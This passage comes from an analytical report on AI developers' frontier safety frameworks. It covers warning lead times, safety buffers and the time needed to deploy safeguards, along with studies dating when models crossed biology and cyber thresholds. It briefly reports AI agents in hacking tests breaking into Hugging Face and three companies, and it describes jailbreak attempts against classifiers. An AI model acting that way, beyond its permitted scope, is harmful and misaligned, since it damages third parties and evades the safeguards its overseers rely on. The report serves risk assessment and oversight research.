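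Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) criticise this lack of disclosure in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work with SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and they scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. They gave Google DeepMind 10% for how clearly it commits to a testing frequency, in part because it does not describe its safety buffer. Anthropic, the only company to specify both a calendar interval and a compute interval, scored 100%. Naver, a South Korean internet company that promises a test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, scored 90%. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less.

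The criticism of Google DeepMind is fair, because outsiders need both the interval and the buffer to calculate how much notice a system guarantees, and the company now gives neither. But Anthropic's full marks don't mean its tests guaranteed any notice, because it had already abandoned its numerical buffer, and frequent tests without a buffer can still come too late. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments exist, not how good they are.

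Uncertainty about the buffer is a reason to publish a range, though there is a reasonable case for dropping the numbers altogether. A published figure of 6x suggests a precision that nobody had, since the pass-mark example shows that a nominal 6x could easily have been 3x or 16x. A company that tunes its tests to an arbitrary figure may also neglect better evidence. Even so, if Google DeepMind said it believed its buffer was between 3x and 10x, readers could at least work out that a test every 6x might come too late.

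Stelling and colleagues also argue that unexplained changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its promises. Anthropic gave its reasons when it removed the buffer, but Google DeepMind gave none in the part of its new framework on testing.

### Scoring the warnings from 2024 to 2026

Scoring the warnings in effective compute requires figures for both the model that prompted each warning and the model that the company later designated, measured against the same baseline. It isn't clear that any of the three developers has published these figures. Outsiders would also struggle to estimate them. Anthropic, for example, requires external reviewers of its risk reports to keep a model's architecture, cost and size confidential.

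An analyst can still convert the calendar leads into growth in effective compute by assuming that each developer progressed at a steady rate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by a factor of g^(d/365) over a lead of d days. The last column similarly converts the leads into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the best models gain about 15 points a year.

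| Case | Lead to designation | Factor at g = 15 | Factor at g = 30 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | 87 days | 1.9x | 2.2x | 3.6 |
| OpenAI, biology | 142 days | 2.9x | 3.8x | 5.8 |
| Google DeepMind, biology | 0 days | 1x | 1x | 0 |
| OpenAI, cyber High | 78 days | 1.8x | 2.1x | 3.2 |
| OpenAI, cyber Critical | 25 days | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.0 |

None of the leads reaches 6x, even at the faster growth rate. Google DeepMind's biology warning and OpenAI's Critical warning also fall short of 1.5x, the smallest lead that Anthropic's 2023 design would have allowed. The comparison overstates the companies' leads if their models crossed the thresholds before the designations, because the 2023 designs measured notice up to the crossing.

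But the table only restates the calendar leads in other units. A company that made no progress for 87 days would get the same 1.9x as one that made a breakthrough in that time. An independent measure requires scores for the actual models.

#### From o3 to GPT-5

The closest available comparison is for OpenAI's biology case. Deep research, which prompted the warning, ran on an early version of o3, and ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI designated, belonged to the same family. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 scores 2.9 points higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (150.0 against 147.1), which at 15 points a year is 2.9 ÷ 15 × 12 ≈ 2.3 months of progress. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days (3.7 months) later, so its released models improved more slowly than the trend over that period.

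If ChatGPT agent's general ability lay between that of o3 and GPT-5, the step from o3 to ChatGPT agent was worth at most 2.3 months of typical progress. The table gives 5.8 points for the same case, twice the distance from o3 to GPT-5. By this measure, when OpenAI gave its warning in February, its models already had most of the general ability of the model it designated in July. This agrees with the count of model families, which also put the two models very close together, and suggests that the 142-day lead overstates how early the warning came.

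The early o3 behind deep research may have scored lower than the version OpenAI released in April, which would make the lead longer. Small errors in the scores also matter because the scores are so close. An error of half a point changes the lead by 0.4 months, and a trend of 14 points a year instead of 15 would make the lead 2.5 months.

The original buffers can also be roughly converted into index points. If effective compute grows 15x a year while the index rises 15 points, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes about 7.9 months, during which the index rises about 10 points (7.9 ÷ 12 × 15). That is slightly more than the gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The 2.9-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 corresponds to only about a 1.7x increase in effective compute.

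### General progress and specific dangers

The index combines results from many tests, few of which have much to do with weapons or hacking. A model can gain several points by getting better at mathematics without becoming any more useful to someone trying to grow a virus. It can also become much more dangerous in one area while its overall score hardly changes.

The 2025 warnings include examples of both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was generally stronger than the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet but did about as well in Anthropic's biology uplift trial. By contrast, the scores of OpenAI's models on hacking challenges rose much faster in late 2025 than the length of the tasks they could complete.

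A threshold can therefore be much nearer or further away than a general measure implies. Suppose an analyst believes a cyber threshold is 6 index points above the current best model. At 15 points a year, that is about five months away. If hacking ability is improving three times as fast as general progress suggests, the threshold is less than two months away. A safety buffer set in index points would also provide only a third of the expected time, without anyone noticing.

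Effective compute has the same weakness when a developer measures it by how well a model predicts ordinary text. Anthropic later tried to fix this by redefining a 4x increase as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what it would get by training the baseline model with four times the compute. It planned to track this during pretraining using a weighted set of data from areas such as coding and science.

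This brings the measure closer to the danger, but the result depends on the choice of tasks and their weights, and two reasonable choices could give different factors for the same model. Scores on a narrow set of tasks are also noisier than a loss measured over a large amount of text, and the test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another measure.

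### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

Effective compute was a better guide when most of a model's ability came from pretraining. Reinforcement learning can now make a model much better at solving long problems without making it much better at predicting text. If a developer measures effective compute only by pretraining loss, two models built on the same base will appear to have the same effective compute, however different their abilities are.

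The three-month rules were meant to cover such improvements. They used calendar time because Anthropic, as it explained in 2025, had no metric for estimating the effect of fine-tuning and better elicitation more precisely. A calendar rule works as long as these improvements are modest over each interval. If six months of reinforcement learning can improve a model as much as a 6x increase in pretraining compute, a model could improve by the full 6x buffer between two tests while its measured effective compute stayed the same.

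Anthropic's original definition of a dangerous model had a related gap. In 2023, Anthropic counted a model as having an ASL-3 capability if post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training budget could bring it out. That was a sensible allowance for what a thief might spend on fine-tuning stolen weights, but a developer running a large reinforcement learning programme can spend far more. The developer could therefore start with a model that did not meet the definition and finish with one that did, without any more pretraining.

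Many recent models do better when they use more computing power to answer, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches at once, so they have no single level of ability to compare with a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for biology, works this way. A measure based on training compute would have missed any part of its advantage over Gemini 2.5 Pro that came from extra reasoning rather than extra training.

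Anthropic dealt with this in its 2023 autonomy tests by capping each attempt at a task at about $1,000 of computing, roughly the cost of an expert's working day. The company would raise the cap to allow for known efficiency gains that it had not yet built in. The 6x buffer therefore applied to a model working within that budget. A well-funded attacker could spend $10,000 per attempt, and the same $1,000 buys more reasoning each year as the cost of running models falls. A developer could show how much the budget matters by running its early-warning tests at several budgets and publishing the lowest one at which the model sets off the alert.

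## Comparing the lead with the time safeguards need

A lead of 87 days is plenty for a company that needs a month to put its safeguards in place, and far too short for one that needs a year. To tell the two apart, one subtracts the deployment time, which is how long the company takes to get a safeguard working:

safeguard margin = lead time − deployment time

The lead time here runs from the warning to the day the safeguard has to be ready. Larch's developer got the warning on 1 March and planned to release Larch-2 on 1 November, 245 days later. If its classifiers and monitoring take 200 days to build and test, they are ready on 17 September, which leaves a margin of 45 days.

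The developer also has to protect the weights from theft. Suppose it needs 300 days to hire a security team and rebuild the systems that store them. Larch-2 finishes training on 10 September, 193 days after the alert, so the margin is 193 − 300 = −107 days. The developer then has a dangerous model that it can't properly protect until 26 December.

### Why weight security has the earlier deadline

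In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to have the security measures for an ASL-3 model in place before it trained one. It had to have the safeguards against misuse ready before anyone, including its own staff, used the model. OpenAI makes a similar distinction for High models.

A developer that is late with its misuse safeguards can postpone the launch. Postponing doesn't protect the weights, because a thief can copy them from storage before the launch. The developer could stop training before the model becomes dangerous, but only if the warning comes early enough.

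### How long the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 took

Anthropic was working on its ASL-3 safeguards long before its warning of 24 February 2025. In September 2023 it said it was "currently preparing" them, and it had started on the security measures. *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, which Anthropic posted on 20 May 2024, mentions teams developing ASL-3 controls.

Some version of the classifiers probably existed by that summer. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard system it had not yet released. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) dates the offer to 8 August.

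*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) reported a test in which 405 people were invited to extract answers to ten dangerous questions from a model protected by a prototype safeguard. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, but a later version increased the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by only 0.38 percentage points.

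Anthropic therefore had working classifiers before the warning, but had not yet decided to launch a model under the full ASL-3 safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet that its next frontier model would get the safeguards, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready early and expected to need several rounds of improvement.

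The company then paid outsiders to attack the new classifiers, which were protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time. It was still finalising its safeguards in May, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, spoke to Perrigo for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. They took effect with the launch of Opus 4 on 22 May.

The deployment time depends on which of these dates counts as the start.

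| Start of the clock | What happened | Days to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Sept 2023 | First policy, with preparations under way | 611 |
| 20 May 2024 | Post about teams developing ASL-3 controls | 367 |
| 8 Aug 2024 | Bounty for jailbreaks of the unreleased system | 287 |
| 15 Oct 2024 | Published plan for the ASL-3 safeguards | 219 |
| 24 Feb 2025 | Warning | 87 |

All five figures end at the launch because Anthropic has not said when each safeguard was ready. Some safeguards may have been finished weeks earlier.

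"Ready" is also hard to define for a safeguard that people keep attacking. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public test of earlier classifiers with eight questions. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The deployed classifiers may be easier to beat because they are smaller and Anthropic aimed for fewer wrongful refusals. The company can often fix a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. A developer that was ready at launch can therefore fall behind later.

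### How long OpenAI took

Much less is public about the preparations for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI announced them on 18 June 2025 and released the model with the safeguards for High on 17 July, 29 days later. In August 2026, OpenAI said the June announcement had outlined "the steps we were taking", including stronger safeguards, more testing and additional security controls. Some of the work had therefore probably begun before 18 June. If OpenAI started on the day of its February warning, the safeguards took up to 142 days.

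OpenAI had much less time with Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, 27 days after its warning of 7 August. The security requirements it introduced with the warning included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met these requirements.

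The two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August followed an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was not a response to the Astra warning, and Astra was not involved in the incident, although the pause also stopped some of its training. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August but appears to have meant it for future versions of Astra. The 21 days between the warning and the restart therefore don't measure how long the released model's safeguards took.

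OpenAI also had earlier work to build on. It first treated a model as High on 5 February, 210 days before Astra's release, and had improved its cyber safeguards with each launch since then. For Astra, it put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The limited launch probably saved time too, because OpenAI could release Astra before its safeguards were good enough to offer the most advanced cyber features to everyone. Only a small group of testers got those features at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

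### Starting the clock when the work began

The basic formula assumes that work starts on the day of the warning. If it started earlier, the head start has to be added:

safeguard margin = lead time + head start − deployment time

For Opus 4, the August 2024 bounty came 200 days before the warning, so the margin at launch was 87 + 200 − 287 = 0 days. Counting from the warning would also give zero (87 − 87), but would wrongly suggest that Anthropic could build these safeguards in 87 days.

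Leaving out the head start gives an estimate of how late each company would have been if it had waited for its own warning before starting and then taken just as long.

| Model | Warning to release | Known work to release | Margin without a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 days | 287 days, from the August 2024 bounty | −200 days |
| ChatGPT agent | 142 days | 29 days, from the June 2025 announcement | +113 days |
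| Astra | 27 days | 210 days, from the first High safeguards | −183 days |

On these figures, Anthropic's safeguards would have been ready on 8 December 2025 instead of 22 May. OpenAI seems to have had nearly four months to spare with ChatGPT agent, but it probably looks that way because OpenAI published so little about what it did before June.

The estimates for Opus 4 and Astra could be too high or too low. Work on the classifiers must have started before Anthropic could offer them for testing, which would make the shortfall larger. But teams work faster with a deadline, and neither company spent every day of those months on these safeguards. A rushed programme might have taken half as long, but at 144 days, Anthropic would still have been 57 days late for Opus 4.

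### Measuring the delay instead

The margin at release can't be negative if a developer refuses to release a model until the safeguards are ready. The developer then releases the model on the planned date or the day the safeguards are finished, whichever is later.

Suppose Larch's misuse safeguards take 300 days instead of 200, and the developer waits for them. It releases Larch-2 on 26 December, 300 days after the alert, so the margin at release is 300 − 300 = 0. By this measure the warning came just in time, but the company had planned to launch on 1 November. The delay shows how far the warning fell short:

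delay = deployment time − planned lead time (or zero, if the safeguards are ready early)

For Larch, the delay is 300 − 245 = 55 days. The delay is also a better guide to how much pressure the company was under, because a company that loses 55 days of sales has a stronger reason to skimp on safeguards than one whose safeguards were ready before the model.

The public record gives only limits for the real cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Astra may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Outsiders don't know the planned release date, so they can say only that the warning delayed Astra by at most 27 days, because the model was still unreleased on 7 August. The Hugging Face incident may have caused some of that delay.

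There is no sign that Opus 4 was delayed. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic didn't want to affect customers, which suggests it was trying hard to avoid a delay. But the model's planned release date isn't public either, so a delay of a week or two would have gone unnoticed. Developers could show whether a warning delayed a release by recording the planned date on the day of the warning and publishing it after the launch.

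Even then, a company could hide a shortfall by planning a late launch, releasing a model without its most dangerous features, or lowering its standard for readiness. Anthropic's May 2025 policy (version 2.2) allowed interim measures when the company could not implement the ASL-3 safeguards at once. Whether such a launch counts as on time depends on how good the interim measures are.

### Models in use before release

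Delaying a release does not reduce the risks of internal use. If Larch's safeguards are ready on 1 November, the planned release date, the margin at release is zero. But the company has been using Larch-2 internally since 15 September, so the margin for internal use is −47 days.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required automated detection of harmful use both inside and outside the company, and required Anthropic to keep logs of internal use for at least 30 days. Practice in 2026 fell short of that standard. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan of GovAI said that AI companies often run models internally before "internal safeguards have been deployed". Anthropic had acknowledged in July that its models lacked the public versions' monitoring and classifiers when they hacked three companies during tests. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards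 off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Testers have good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure how dangerous a model is if it refuses dangerous requests. But this justifies removing only the refusals and the classifiers that block answers. Testers still need isolation and monitoring, and probably more of both, because the model has fewer restraints.

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover all training and use with tools. OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools on 7 August, after several days of testing the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, so if Astra was already at Critical during those tests, the margin for internal use was negative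 by at least a few days. The margin at release still looks like zero.

### How much notice the security teams had

Anthropic and outside partners tested Opus 4 before its release on 22 May 2025, so the weights existed before then. Anthropic has not published the date when training ended or the date when each control was ready. Assuming the weights were finished 30 days before launch, the security team had 87 − 30 = 57 days between the public warning and the finished weights. Any controls ready only at launch would have had a margin of −30 days.

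Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, these limits could slow a theft enough for the company to notice it. The limits were in place at launch, but Anthropic expects to tighten them over time. About 5.2% of the company's employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the lower end of the 5–10% that its standard anticipated.

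The deployment time also depends on who the company is trying to keep out. The ASL-3 standard covers threats from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It excludes governments that specifically target Anthropic, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. A standard that included them would have taken longer to meet, so the same 57 days would have left a worse margin.

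Astra's weights already existed when OpenAI gave its warning. Pausing internal work on the model left fewer systems through which someone could access the weights, but the stored copies still needed protection.

#### "Multiple years of advance planning"

Anthropic expected security for ASL-4, the level after the one it activated for Opus 4, to take far longer. In its 2023 policy, it estimated that protecting weights at ASL-4 would probably require new research and "multiple years of advance planning". The aim was to make theft prohibitively expensive even for a government with help from many employees and from the model itself. Anthropic was more optimistic about ASL-3, and thought its requirements might start to matter "in the next year or two", which they did after 20 months.

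If "multiple years" means at least two, the deployment time is 730 days or more. That is more than eight times the 87 days between Anthropic's warning and Opus 4, five times OpenAI's 142 days and 27 times the 27 days for Astra. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, even the full 6x buffer in Anthropic's original design would have given about eight months' notice, leaving the security team at least 16 months short.

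Anthropic presented the estimate as an early guess and has since replaced the policy. AI could also shorten the work, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. But AI can't quickly make a building secure, and in May 2025, 20 months after making the estimate, Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to government attacks. Unless a company is willing to stop training for a year or more, it has to start this work based on a forecast, long before any model passes an alert threshold.

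### Building safeguards without a warning

Anthropic built its classifiers before its tests gave a public warning, which may raise the question of whether developers need early-warning tests at all. Sharma and colleagues did their research to meet the commitments in Anthropic's safety policy, which dates from 2023. Any company that expects its models to become dangerous eventually could also prepare safeguards in advance, and the length of the lead would then hardly matter.

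The main reply is that building a safeguard and using it are separate decisions, and using it costs money every day. The improved classifiers in Sharma and colleagues' paper increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. OpenAI estimates that monitoring Astra adds about 20% to the computing used for the monitored activity, and it warns that the safeguards will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A company has little reason to accept the extra computing and interruptions for a model it considers harmless, especially if its competitors don't.

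A warning can change that decision. Anthropic had tested its classifiers by January 2025 but committed to the full ASL-3 safeguards for its next leading model only after seeing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Its policy also tied safeguards to the product schedule. In 2023 remarks published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, advised other companies to make clear to staff that missing a safety deadline would affect their ability to train and ship models. A test result is one of the few things that can set the date for such a deadline.

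The reply is convincing for classifiers and monitoring, which a company can build in advance and switch on within weeks. It is much weaker for weight security, where most of the cost comes before the safeguard works. A company that waits for a warning before paying that cost will probably have a dangerous model before it can secure the weights.

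## Bounding a crossing date that was never observed

Whether Anthropic had a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready depends on when one of its models first crossed the biological threshold, and nobody knows that date. Test results give an uncertain earliest date and no latest date.

### What a test result can establish

A test that validly rules out the ability in one model sets the earliest possible crossing date, and a test that confirms the ability in a later model sets the latest. Statisticians call a case censored when they know only that the event fell before, after or between certain dates.

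Suppose Larch's developer shows on 1 March that Larch-1 lacks the threshold ability and designates Larch-2 as a precaution on 1 October. A laboratory study later confirms the ability in Larch-3, which finished training on 1 April of the next year. An outsider can conclude that the 1 March warning gave between 0 and 396 days' notice. The latest possible crossing date is 1 April even if the study took until autumn, because the weights it tested existed by then.

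The October designation doesn't narrow that range, because "cannot rule out" can be true whether or not the model has the ability. All three biology designations of 2025 were precautionary, so none of them gives an earliest or latest date for the crossing.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the last model for which Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. If that decision was right, the crossing came after 24 February 2025 and the warning was not late. But the test results were mixed, and if the decision was wrong, the crossing could have come before the warning.

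The crossing has no latest date, because Anthropic has not confirmed the ability in any later model. If Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, the earliest date would have moved to that model's launch, but in October 2026 it was still treating its models as having the ability.

### Why the date stays unknown

Some of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the thresholds. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it admitted that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially uncertain whether they had passed it. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show its evidence to governments and other companies and persuade them to act too, but its own doubts left it with a weak case. It attributed those doubts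 to a science of evaluation that was not yet good enough to settle such questions.

The wording also changes. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Readers of the February 2026 version pointed out that AI "doubling the rate of progress" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic specified in April that it meant the first. Because progress also depends on computing power, researchers could well become twice as productive before the rate of progress doubles, so the two readings could have quite different crossing dates.

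Even with a precise threshold, developers would still be testing stand-ins for the dangerous task, and the results conflict. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) compares several of the company's models on two of these stand-ins. Every model beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished questions about virology troubleshooting, but every model, including o3, scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory protocols. An analyst would conclude that OpenAI had crossed the threshold by August 2025 if they set it at the virology average, but not if they set it at the expert median on the protocol test.

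A model may also have abilities that its testers fail to draw out. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought this omission was unlikely to have hidden much ability, but those tests are still a weak basis for ruling out a crossing in 2024.

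Ruling a capability out gets harder as models approach the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. The evidence for the earliest possible crossing date therefore tends to be weakest when models are closest to the threshold.

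### The case for an early crossing in biology

The main evidence that models crossed the biological threshold early is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. TIME reports that a team from the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab, the Brazilian university UFABC and SecureBio made the test, consulting virologists to write very difficult questions about what goes wrong in laboratory procedures. According to eWeek, the test has 322 questions that combine text and images to test fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge.

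The scoring makes low percentages look worse than they are. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random on four statements would be right once in 2^4 = 16 tries, about 6% of the time, and much less often on ten. In the expert comparison, virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look up anything, but couldn't ask a colleague or an AI model.

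| Test-taker | VCT score |
|---|---|
| PhD-level virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 26.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% |

The two Claude scores come from TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The October model came out four months before Anthropic's warning. If a lack of expert troubleshooting is what holds novices back, a model that troubleshoots better than experts may already have crossed the threshold, in which case the warning was at least four months late. The same reasoning applied to the June model gives a delay of about eight months. Anthropic's own tests also suggest an earlier crossing, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the October model on virology questions and in the company's uplift trial.

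AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the test, argues that the dangerous capabilities people had been waiting for "may be arriving now". That would put the crossing near April 2025, after Anthropic's warning but before Opus 4.

A model's own score doesn't show that a novice can use its knowledge. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the VCT they scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 became available partway through, but only 11% of participants in the study used it.

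Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate across all their tests, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.4. On the VCT alone, it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, a factor of about 5.4.

These scores don't prove that a crossing occurred. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the test to assess a newer model, describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out an attack. On a longer virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. Participants with AI models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature. The result is less reliable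 because the human participants were missing part of the instructions, but it suggests that models help least when someone already has the right document.

The models alone also often outscored the novices using them, by 49.2% to 25.3% on a molecular biology test. This complicates the idea of a crossing date, because whether a model crosses a threshold for helping novices depends on the novices as well as the model. If people get better at using AI, a model released in 2025 could cross the threshold in 2026 without any change to its weights.

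### The case for a later crossing, or none

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a randomized trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 were assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the models available from the start included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had designated five weeks earlier.

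Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and trained them only in safety and, for four hours, in using AI models. Participants also had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

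| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with AI models did worse on the main outcome by one person, which is too small a difference to mean anything. It did better at growing cells, and succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. After the trial, they combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% chance it helped at all.

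In its assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic estimated that the risk would stay acceptable if uplift in a realistic trial was at most 2.8 times. The top of Hong and colleagues' range is below that, which suggests that Opus 4 and its competitors had not crossed the threshold by the summer of 2025. But the 1.42 figure is for one task, and making a weapon takes many. If the same gain applied independently to three tasks in a row, the combined uplift would be 1.42^3 ≈ 2.9, just above Anthropic's limit. The researchers estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the core sequence, so the gains don't seem to have multiplied in this way, though nobody has measured uplift for a full attack.

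#### Why low completion rates leave the question open

Only nine people in the trial finished the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, with a rate of 6 of 77 (7.8%).

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. The internet group's actual completion rate was 6.6%. At that rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to about 12%. The result therefore can't rule out such an effect, so it doesn't move the earliest date for a crossing past Opus 4.

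The trial may also have understated what the models could do for a determined person. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences that participants couldn't correct. But participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to find suppliers, which could have had the opposite effect. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

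Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, six days before Anthropic complained that laboratory studies were slow and ambiguous. Anthropic may well have had this trial in mind, since the Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it. The delay makes a trial much less useful for deciding what to do about the newest model, but it doesn't matter for dating a crossing. A clear positive result would still have shown that at least one developer had crossed the threshold by August 2025.

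#### Reconciling the two studies

Two studies tested many of the same models but got very different results. Zhang and colleagues found that novices did 5.4 times as well on a written virology test with AI as without it, while Hong and colleagues found that AI helped novices do perhaps 1.4 times as well in the laboratory. Anthropic considered uplift of five times or more a significant added risk, so the same generation of models would exceed its threshold on the first result and fall well below it on the second. Anthropic designed that threshold for a different kind of trial, which is another reason not to treat either result as conclusive.

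The disagreement comes down to whether novices fail mainly because they lack knowledge or because they lack hands-on skill. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do a procedure teaches things that a written answer doesn't. The laboratory trial is also closer to the thresholds, which are about creating threats rather than answering questions about them, so it should probably count for more despite its small numbers.

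People with access to much more evidence have not said the matter is settled either. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes an open letter from technology leaders, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calling for compulsory screening of DNA orders. The signatories call it a "real possibility" that barriers of knowledge "will meaningfully erode". They were trying to persuade Congress rather than date a crossing, but they put the erosion in the future.

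### Better bounds for cyberattacks

Crossings are easier to date in cybersecurity because testers can run a realistic attack on a practice network. One such test is The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

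AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. If a threshold described exactly that ability, its crossing date would be April 2026 at the latest. The result doesn't set a latest date for a threshold about well-defended targets, because the practice network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert.

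The results also show how much an estimate can change without a new product. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before. Scores were still rising at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), so a tester with a higher token limit might have dated the ability earlier.

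Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, and point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support them, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The GPT-5.5 result strengthens the evidence for dating the crossing, because it means that two companies had models with this ability by spring 2026.

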